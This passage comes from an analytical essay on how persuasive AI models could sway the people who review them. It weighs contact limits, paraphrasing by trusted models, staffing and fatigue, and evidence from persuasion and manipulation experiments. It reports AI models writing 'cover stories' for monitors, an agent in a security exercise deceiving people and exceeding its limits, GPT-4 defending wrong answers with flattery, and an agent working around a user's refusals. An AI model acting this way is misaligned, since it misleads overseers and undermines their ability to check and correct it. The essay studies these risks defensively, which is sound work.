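The forum proposal would also stop advanced models from keeping long-term memories of whisperers or their conversations, so that a model couldn't build a profile of someone and tailor its arguments to that person. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a similar measure, in which a weaker, trusted model deletes identifying details from the stronger model's memory. The weaker model would sometimes delete things the stronger one needed for its work, so frequent cleaning would make the stronger model less useful. In a test, a reviewer might mistake the effects of the cleaning for a fault in the model.

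Limiting contact may help less than it seems. *LLM Wardens* (2026) found no robust evidence that a manipulative model did better when it had a personality profile of its target and a short account of what the person knew. But a profile like this contains much less information than months of conversation, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage from long memory. Deleting the model's memory also would not stop the reviewer from growing attached to the model.

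The last proposed limit is to have a weaker model paraphrase what the stronger one writes before the reviewer reads it, which should remove flattery, urgency and other effects of style. The weaker model could also paraphrase the reviewer's messages so that the writing reveals less about the reviewer. Kori also proposes showing the same answer to different operators in different formats, as a table, a list or ordinary prose.

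Dassanayake and colleagues expect paraphrasing to work best against appeals to emotion and bias. They think it would do very little against lies, offers of reward or well-reasoned arguments for a bad conclusion, since all of these survive a change of wording. They acknowledge that nobody had yet shown any of their proposed protocols to work.

Paraphrasing a model's output also creates a problem for reviewers testing for flattery, because it would remove the flattery they need to see. The company could store the original and have an automated monitor check its style while the reviewer judges the content. It would also have to keep reviewers' reactions to the paraphrase out of the model's training, as the forum proposal recommends. Otherwise, training could favour whatever still influences people after rewording.

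### If the assumptions are wrong

The forum proposal is based on the assumption that influence is gradual, hard to detect and unable to spread from one person to another. Some measures fail if influence is sudden, and different ones fail if it can spread.

| Measure | If one reply can be enough | If a persuaded person can persuade others |
|---|---|---|
| Message and session caps | Fail, because the reply can arrive in the first session | Reduce direct exposure but not what colleagues pass on |
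| Text before voice and video | Helps only if the reply depends on sound or pictures | Does nothing about colleagues |
| Dedicated group with no other access | Still limits what a persuaded member can do | Fails if a member can win over someone with access |
| Approval by a partner | Protects the second person only if the approver blocks the reply | Fails if the partners meet outside the session |
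| No memory of reviewers | Fails, because the model needs no history | Does nothing about colleagues |
| Rewording | Helps if the effect lies in the wording | Lets through any argument that a reviewer could repeat |

The dedicated group protects best against a sudden effect, but it would also be weakened most if influence spread from person to person. A company unsure about both assumptions would also need a safeguard at the point of decision, such as a second approval from someone outside the whisperers' circle. For a model the company suspects of being dangerously persuasive, the forum proposal also lists the option of not training or deploying it.

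If colleagues or software could reliably notice influence, all these measures would still work, but many would not be worth the trouble, because a company could let reviewers talk freely with models and step in when it saw a problem. *LLM Wardens* gives some reason to hope for this, since an advisory model helped people resist manipulation, at least under experimental conditions.

### The cost in staff

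How much a time limit affects staffing depends on how much of the day reviewers now spend with the model's output. At a hypothetical company, each reviewer works eight hours a day and spends ten minutes on each transcript. The company must review 1,200 transcripts a day, which takes 200 hours.

| Rule | Hours of exposure a day | Transcripts per reviewer | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 | 48 | 25 |
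| One hour on, one hour off | 4 | 24 | 50 |
| Two hours a day, as in Kori | 2 | 12 | 100 |

If two people had to read every transcript, the last two rows would rise to 100 and 200 reviewers. But hardly anyone reads transcripts for eight hours without a break. A reviewer who already spends two hours a day on meetings and reports gets through 36 transcripts, so the company starts with 34 reviewers, and alternating hours would increase that number by about half. If reviewers already spend half their time away from the model's output and can schedule that time in alternate hours, the rule requires no extra reviewers.

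The forum proposal applies its limits to people who interact with a model. The case for extending them to people who only read transcripts is weaker. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message for one OpenAI model and 52 per cent more for another, so the fixed message still had about two-thirds of the effect. However, that message was meant to persuade, unlike most transcripts.

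The limit on messages reduces live conversation far more than the breaks do. At the pace of that experiment, a tester could fit about 53 seven-turn conversations into eight hours. With one message every four minutes and alternate hours off, the tester would fit in about eight. Ten whisperers working in pairs could send a total of 300 messages a day. By The Next Web's figures, contractors had roughly 364,000 exchanges a day on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Whisperers would cover only the first stage of testing, but they would probably miss any faults that appear only once in several thousand messages.

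### What short conversations miss

Some faults appear only in long conversations, so holding many short ones won't reveal them. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports that Bing's strange replies came in sessions of 15 or more questions. A tester limited to five exchanges would never have seen them, and a whisperer would reach the fifteenth question just as the hour ended. The forum proposal does not specify whether the same conversation could continue after the break. If it could, the rule would delay a long conversation but not prevent it.

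*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models flatter users, pass themselves off as human or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. The researchers tested 15 models on the opening messages of real conversations and on conversations of two to five turns. Every model showed at least one fault in a larger share of the conversations than of the opening messages. This is partly because longer conversations give a model more chances to go wrong, and partly because the researchers chose conversations where ChatGPT's first fault came after the opening.

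The change in the rankings is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on openings but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations, mainly because they used flattery and artificially human speech far more often there. Both habits build rapport, so a company worried about influence on its reviewers has particular reason to look for them. Even the strictest caps leave room for five turns, so the finding is a stronger argument against testing single replies than against an hourly limit.

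OpenAI has reported a similar problem in its own products. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later reported that an updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. The weakness may therefore be shrinking, but a company can only know that by examining long conversations.

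Defenders of contact limits reply that a company can let some people have these conversations, provided that those people cannot approve anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support. The company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model built for long tasks, and found unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited use. The faults appeared during long tasks rather than long chats, so people could have found some of them by reading records afterwards. Still, the company learned about them without exposing everyone to the model.

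To some extent, AI companies already separate the people who have long contact with models from those who make decisions about them, as Anthropic does with its contractors and outside interviewers. But the decision-makers still rely on those people's reports, so a tester charmed by a model may pass its influence on to them in a reassuring assessment. Sending the original records along with the assessment would help, especially if someone who had never talked to the model read a sample of them. After Blake Lemoine, managers may also find it easy to dismiss an alarming report from a tester who has spent months with a model, even though the report could be right.

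The separation is weakest among senior staff, who may use the model for their own work. The whisperer proposal would keep senior staff away from the model until it passed its persuasiveness checks, but a decision on public release can come much later. The few people who make that decision could use only an older model until then, which would be far less disruptive than halving every reviewer's day.

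## The case that staffing rules address the wrong danger

Contact limits and second signatures both guard against a model persuading a reviewer. Some critics think this will seldom happen, and that reviewers will let dangerous things through mainly because they are bored, overloaded or too ready to defer to a machine. If they are right, a company should spend its money on shorter shifts and smaller queues. Others think a far more capable model would get past any staffing rule, in which case a company shouldn't rely on reviewers at all.

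### Human resistance to persuasion

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots change people's opinions in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. Experimenters avoid the problem of attention by paying people to use a chatbot, but political campaigns can't avoid it. Simon cites an estimate that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each person a chatbot persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, against $100 with traditional methods. Chatbots produce text for almost nothing, so most of that money would presumably go to finding an audience.

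The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a more general argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* and in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Communication survives in a species only if listeners gain from it on average, because otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. Mercier concludes that humans came to accept so much information from each other only because they check it against what they already believe and what they know of the source. He thinks people reject true claims more often than they accept false ones. He does not expect language models to make public debate much worse, though he says he knows little about the models themselves.

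Neither Simon nor Mercier was discussing AI reviewers, and both their arguments rely heavily on attention being scarce. An AI company removes that scarcity when it pays people to read what a model writes. Mercier also grants that a philosopher such as Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person, and he sees time as the main obstacle. A model can answer every objection, and a tester may have hours to raise them.

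Much of the resistance Mercier describes comes from what people already believe. A reviewer opening a new transcript usually has no prior opinion of it, so there is less resistance to overcome. In harder cases, Mercier writes, persuasion takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments" (quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*). Someone who has worked with a model for months and found it nearly always right has some reason to think it both trustworthy and expert. The book's reviewer thinks Mercier underrates self-interested deception even between humans. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the training that makes language models useful may also give them qualities that get past people's usual checks, but this is still a hypothesis.

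Mercier's case is strongest for reviewers who expect a model to mislead them and have time to check. Many reviewers lack the time.

### Boredom, overload and deference

There is better evidence that people stop paying attention. In an Anthropic test reported by the software vendor Hyrax, people approving an agent's commands stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise both results, since it was promoting a classifier that takes over the job of approving commands. Even so, a fall of more than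 two-thirds in the detection rate within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI agents said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or already trusted the system. One recalled examining the agent's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose to pay less attention and thought this was a sensible use of their time, while others did not notice their attention slipping.

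*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who clicked through familiar prompts and gave up on reading the accompanying information because there was too much of it. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach each time, until the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the intended limit. Such persistence could wear someone down even if the agent wrote nothing persuasive.

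Experience may change how people supervise agents rather than make them careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted agents more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. This could be efficient for ordinary coding, but it works badly for actions that do immediate damage.

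Researchers knew about these problems long before language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links complacency to heavy workloads, in which an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. It discusses complacency together with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The review covers experts as well as novices and finds that simple practice does not cure complacency, so a company can't count on experienced reviewers being immune.

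A more recent experiment measured which errors people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of simple mistakes such as confused digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of figures that did not fit the task's definitions, even though those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

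Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. People who thought well of AI and automation missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. This makes scepticism about AI a better-supported hiring criterion for reviewers than low neuroticism, which the forum proposal for "model whisperers" would screen for. But the researchers measured these attitudes rather than changing them, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect performance.

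Other results suggest that laziness doesn't fully explain how people check. When participants had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they made fewer corrections, as the researchers had predicted. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped later behaviour. We therefore can't be sure whether a good first week with a model makes a reviewer relax. Ten short tasks are also too few to bore anyone as a full day of transcripts might, and online workers have less at stake than a company's safety staff.

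### Staffing for attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell, who had disagreed with Blake Lemoine about LaMDA, and her co-authors start from a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

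Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, sharing long tasks between several people, and having staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend that agents complete a logical unit of work before presenting it for approval as a whole, that software check anything that needs no judgement, and that managers drop targets that reward reviewers for speed. Most of this advice comes from research on other kinds of automation, and they do not test it on people who review AI systems' work.

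Shorter shifts would probably help only modestly. If everyone in Anthropic's test had stayed as alert as they were early in a session, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 143. That is a worthwhile gain, but they would still have missed five in six, because people missed most dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired.

Reducing the number of decisions looks more promising. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Some of those rejections must come from users who wanted something else, so the difference does not show that people spot danger better in a plan. But a company that asks too often may lose the check entirely, because tired users may turn it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code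 auto mode* mentions a setting that disables every permission prompt, which the company considers unsafe in most situations.

Something has to sort the decisions that people no longer make. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. This is a strong argument for letting software decide on routine commands. But smaller queues reduce reviewers' fatigue partly by moving trust from them to the automated monitor. The company then depends more on one model's judgement of another, even though Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's.

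Clearer criteria would need to be more than a written list, since the workers in the greenhouse gas experiment had the rules in front of them and still missed most violations. They did much better when they could compare a figure with a table. Reviewers might also do better if a company had them compare an agent's summary with the log of what it did, instead of asking them a question such as "Is this summary misleading?" Some judgements about safety can't be reduced to such comparisons.

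These measures and insider-threat rules take up the same staff hours. If the hypothetical company with 25 reviewers required two people to read every transcript and hired no one new, each reader would have five minutes per transcript instead of ten. A second reader might resist a persuasive argument that had fooled the first, but both would be more likely to miss an ordinary mistake. If inattention is the greater danger, a two-person rule without extra staff could make review worse.

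### Why a tired reviewer may also be easier to influence

Problems of attention and influence overlap more than the critics suggest. If a reviewer barely reads a model's explanation but approves a dangerous action because the explanation sounded confident, it has still influenced the reviewer, even if nobody designed it to persuade.

Mitchell and colleagues expect tired overseers to accept explanations "as long as they are fluent". They add that the problem could grow if a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next model. That model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will encourage further careless approvals. This is a prediction, and they report no case of it happening.

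Attackers might cause the same failure on purpose, using boredom to influence the people who approve an agent's actions. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind has anticipated attacks that tire these people out or give them harmless-looking summaries.

One reasonable objection is that fatigue might protect people from sophisticated persuasion, even as it exposes them to simple reassurance, because someone too tired to read an argument cannot be moved by its reasoning. A company could test this by giving rested and tired reviewers the same bad cases, some with a persuasive explanation and some with none. If fatigue makes people more open to influence, the explanation should increase errors more among tired reviewers than among rested ones. The experiments and interviews described above did not include that comparison.

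Attention alone can't protect reviewers from a persuasive model. A rested reviewer with a short queue will read the model's whole explanation and may ask follow-up questions. This clearly helps against ordinary mistakes, but it also increases the reviewer's exposure to a model that argues well for a bad conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the model's recommendation, which would help in both situations. They also note that breaks, rotation and separate roles still work when a person's judgement has declined. So does a second approval, provided the second person has enough time.

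### Models that could trick any reviewer

Some people doubt that staffing rules would matter against a system much more capable than its overseers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to make this point in 2002 by playing the confined AI in the AI-box games. He reported that by the end of a text conversation, people who had expected to keep him confined had agreed to let him out.

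The games are weak evidence about models, partly because a human played the AI. Yudkowsky played only a few, against volunteers who risked little by giving in. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the volunteers. At most, the games show that some people overestimate their resistance to another person, which is useful to know when a reviewer claims to be immune. They cannot show how often a model would succeed, or whether a second guard would have stopped it.

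More recently, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *AI employees sound alarm*, a report Axios published in November. The sources said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be made safe enough to release. One researcher, who expects models smarter than people to trick them successfully, told Axios that at that point many of the schemes used so far "sort of go out the window".

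That forecast comes from one unnamed person and concerns models that do not exist yet. Mills writes that internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Their views deserve to be taken seriously because they have seen systems that outsiders have not, but the article gives no test results that would let a reader judge how close the danger is.

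Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors, which is a particular problem for staffing rules. An alert, sceptical and rational reviewer who reads a false record may still approve something dangerous, and so may a second reviewer who reads the same record. To catch this, a company needs better evidence more than extra people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log of its actions. This would expose some false accounts, but not a hidden motive behind harmless-looking steps.

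Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use, but that would still leave people in danger. Employees would be the main people exposed, and some of them would also be reviewers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Where the rules would stop working

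Defenders of staffing rules can accept that the rules would fail against a vastly superior model and still want them now, because they may be good enough for models that are only somewhat more persuasive than people. Mercier agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that AI persuasion might level off not far above the most persuasive humans. If it does, the rules could remain useful indefinitely. The researcher who spoke to Axios evidently expects otherwise. A company can't safely base its plans on either prediction, so it needs a way to find out which is right.

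A two-person rule would eventually fail as models became more persuasive. If a model can get one reviewer to approve a bad case with probability *p*, it can get two independent reviewers to approve it with probability *p*². When *p* is 0.1, adding the second reviewer cuts wrong approvals from 10 in 100 bad cases to 1. When *p* is 0.9, it cuts them only from 90 to 81, and getting down to 1 would take 44 independent reviewers. Real reviewers read the same text and share many assumptions, so the protection would probably weaken sooner.

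A company could measure whether staffing rules still work by planting test cases whose right answers it already knows. The model would argue for approving bad cases, first to reviewers working alone with no special protection and then to rested reviewers working under all the rules. For comparison, a skilled human persuader would argue for the same cases. If the protected reviewers approve far fewer bad cases, the rules are helping. If both groups approve bad cases often and at about the same rate, the model is too persuasive for staffing rules to help. A gap that narrows steadily from one model to the next would be an earlier warning.

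A bad result would be more informative than a good one, because a model might detect the test and argue less well than it could, and because a company can only plant cases whose answers people can establish without the model's help. There may be fewer such cases as models improve. But if rested, well-informed reviewers failed even with independent colleagues checking them, the company would have to stop counting human approval as a safeguard for that model, and either restrict what the model can do or not use it.

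## How far a model can move a reviewer in a single conversation

Researchers have compared models with skilled human persuaders on political opinions and charitable gifts, but not on safety decisions. The largest comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. Its researchers mention auditors of AI systems as people a misaligned model might try to persuade, but they did not test anyone in that job.

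### Models against debaters and fundraisers

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the unrelated chat did.

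| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
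| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

Although the debaters chose the issues and could earn prizes of up to £1,000, the researchers found no convincing evidence that any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average model.

Reviewers usually have to say yes or no, so the share of people who changed sides matters more for them than the average shift. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. But these proposals had no right answer, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons.

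In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than an unrelated chat did, and the model raised 21.3 pence more than the unrelated chat.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had made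 things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

Under the whisperers' limit of one message every four minutes, each message could contain a dozen claims. Limiting the length of a model's explanations might reduce its influence more, and would need no extra staff. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered. The limits reduced the models' effect by only about 30 per cent, which left the models as persuasive as coached champions.

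### Steering people towards a bad choice

Reviewers need to know how often a model could lead someone to a wrong decision, and measuring this requires choices with better and worse answers. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants choices with one good option and three harmful ones. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. The harmful products included one with signs of an online scam and one with a low initial price but ongoing fees that would exceed the buyer's budget.

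Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model gave neutral help. Another had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics.

On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the second version and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. On purchases, the paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, but its results section gives 61.4 and 28.3 per cent. The secret instructions therefore raised the rate for purchases by roughly 27 or 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are used. *LLM Wardens* reports a similar success rate, 65.4 per cent, for a model with a hidden goal.

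Giving the model the list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people chose badly, but it made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9 per cent of participants whose model had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose model did not. Most participants in both groups still called the model helpful. Reviewers trained to spot textbook tactics could therefore miss a model that gives plausible advice that favours the wrong choice.

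The rates for most reviewers are probably lower than these. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so participants knew little about them beyond a short description and what the model told them. The model also had each participant's personality scores. Participants lost no money by choosing badly, and even the neutral model's users often switched to a harmful option.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

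The study that comes closest to a reviewer's work looked at Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check a model's answers. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how 72 of them used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the ways the model tried to persuade the consultants. Many of the prompts asked it to explain or justify a suggestion, much as a tester would.

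When a consultant first questioned an answer, GPT-4 tended to add statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open about its work, but it kept the conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. It described errors as minor, displayed its calculations prominently, and said "we" as though the two were partners. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide the financial data.

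There is nothing wrong with a model vigorously defending a correct answer, but GPT-4 also argued for wrong ones, so the consultants could learn little from a vigorous defence about whether an answer was correct. A reviewer who asks "Are you sure?" and receives a page of figures may feel that they have checked the answer when they have only read a longer version of the same argument.

The study mainly describes what the model wrote, not how far the consultants moved. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes a larger trial that gives some idea of the effect on accuracy. It involved 758 consultants from the same firm, some of whom worked on a brand strategy case that may well be the same one. Without AI, 84.5 per cent answered correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The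 model had processed the numbers properly but missed an important clue in the interview notes.

The consultants were experienced professionals doing something close to their normal work, and access to GPT-4 made them worse at it. The result for those who received the introduction is a reason not to assume that people who know how to use a model also know when to doubt it. But the trial can't distinguish persuasion from deference. GPT-4 may have talked some consultants out of the right answer, while others may never have read the interview notes closely enough to find it.

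Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, doubts that the task in the smaller study had a correct answer. If both studies used the same case, his objection is much weaker, because the larger trial scored answers as right or wrong. The number of participants is also unclear, since *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The smaller figure may cover only those who challenged the model.

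Downes also points out that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023, which is a more serious problem. That model is several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with a current one. Newer models might argue more skilfully, or they might give in sooner, since many tend to try to please their users. Giving in wouldn't make them easier to check, because a model that backs down whenever someone objects will abandon right answers along with wrong ones. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat makes sense in either case. They also suggest using a separate model to criticise the first one's answers, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people judging the answers of an AI system that was usually right, found that giving them useful assistance was far from simple.

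### Deception without instructions

In the experiments on opinions, donations and purchases, researchers told the models to persuade people. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that Rep. Casar's office described shows that an agent may try to deceive someone without being told to. The incident involved social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access to something.

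AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Some were attempts to deceive people. The most serious attempts failed, and the person overseeing a software project refused to approve the agent's code. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone and concluded that it did so to complete its task.

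The person who refused was doing much the same job as a reviewer who approves an agent's actions. AISI partly credits human judgement and ordinary security practice with limiting the damage, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people staying vigilant. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often others would refuse. This reviewer also had the advantage of knowing that the code came from a stranger. An employee approving the next step of a familiar coding agent lacks that advantage, and people approve almost all of those requests.

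The test conditions differed from normal use, so ten runs in 122 doesn't estimate how often this would happen there. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI also could not tell how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. Still, the agent targeted a person whose approval it needed, and a company's reviewers are in that position every day.

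### Training and warnings

The largest body of evidence on teaching employees to resist manipulation is about phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get someone to click a harmful link or give away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. The employer sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month, using ten different messages.

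It had randomly divided the employees into five groups. Anyone in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. People in the other four groups saw a training page with either fixed text or an interactive exercise, which gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

Training reduced the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more, with failure rates ranging from 1 or 2 per cent for the least convincing messages to 30 per cent or more for the most convincing. Employees also had to take a security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

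One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later phishing email, though careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. An AI company could deal with the lack of attention by requiring reviewers to complete their training, but the lessons might not last. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefits of security training disappeared within one to five months.

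In one trial, training worked no better than emails warning staff about the consequences of failing a future test. If the main benefit comes from reminding people of the danger, a reminder just before a conversation should work better than an annual course. Two experiments with persuasive models support this.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with models that tried to change their opinions. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt a model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. This reduced the change in their opinions by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 37 to 60 per cent), which was only about two points on a 100-point scale. Some participants also learned which side the model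 would argue for, but this gave no measurable extra protection.

Simply telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to reduce its influence on them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a chatbot on 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. These participants argued back more and felt less warmly towards the chatbot.

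A company could easily show its reviewers a general warning, but it could not tell them a misaligned model's secret purpose, because it would not know it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that a notice may lose some of its effect as people get used to it, which is a particular concern for reviewers who would see it dozens of times a day.

A warning should also come before the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told shoppers, after they had chosen a book, that the experiment had been about AI manipulation. The share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Some may have liked the book regardless of why they chose it, but a company shouldn't assume that explaining the influence afterwards will undo it.

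### How reviewers differ from these participants

**Expertise** in the subject probably protects reviewers a little. In the policy conversations, models beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among less informed participants and by 5.4 points among better informed ones. These figures compare models with human persuaders, so they do not directly show how far informed participants moved. Many of the consultants followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer despite their expertise. A safety reviewer may also be an expert in how models behave but not in the subject of the transcript, such as chemistry or an unfamiliar piece of software.

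**Suspicion** should protect reviewers more. A company pays them to look for faults, so they start roughly where the participants who had read a warning did. The halved effects are therefore a better first guess for reviewers than the full ones, and a further warning may add little. However, sceptical people in the greenhouse gas experiment also rejected more correct figures.

Higher stakes could make reviewers either harder or easier to sway than study participants. The participants had almost nothing to lose, whereas a reviewer's mistake could harm people. Users of AI agents say they check more carefully when more depends on the result. But reviewers may have a personal interest in approving, especially if a release is late or their colleagues are waiting. High stakes are likely to make them more careful only if the company does not punish them for delay.

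Reviewers who have enough time have an advantage over the participants who discussed policy, because they can often check an agent's account against the log of its actions. The participants could not easily separate true claims from false ones during the conversation.

Repeated work probably makes reviewers more vulnerable overall. They may come to recognise a model's habits, but warnings can fade, attention slips over a long session, and each transcript is another chance to be wrong. A reviewer at the hypothetical company who reads 48 transcripts a day would make about one bad decision a month even if only one transcript in a thousand misled them. This could happen without the model's influence growing over time, and in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) a single openly persuasive conversation had far more effect than weeks of covert argument.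 Small risks also added up quickly in the phishing trial, where only about 10 per cent of employees clicked the link in a typical exercise but more than 56 per cent clicked at least once over eight months.

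## How long exposure to a model changes judgement

Most experiments on persuasive models last minutes, but a reviewer may work with the same model for months. In that time the reviewer could become attached to the model. Their judgement could also change, so that they pass a dangerous case they would once have rejected.

Attachment to a model could worsen a reviewer's judgement, since people tend to give those they like the benefit of the doubt. But a doctor can be fond of a patient and still read the scan correctly, and a reviewer who dislikes a model can still grow careless. Researchers have measured attachment to models over several weeks, and changes in political opinion over a similar period, but neither kind of experiment counted the mistakes of people whose job is to judge a model.

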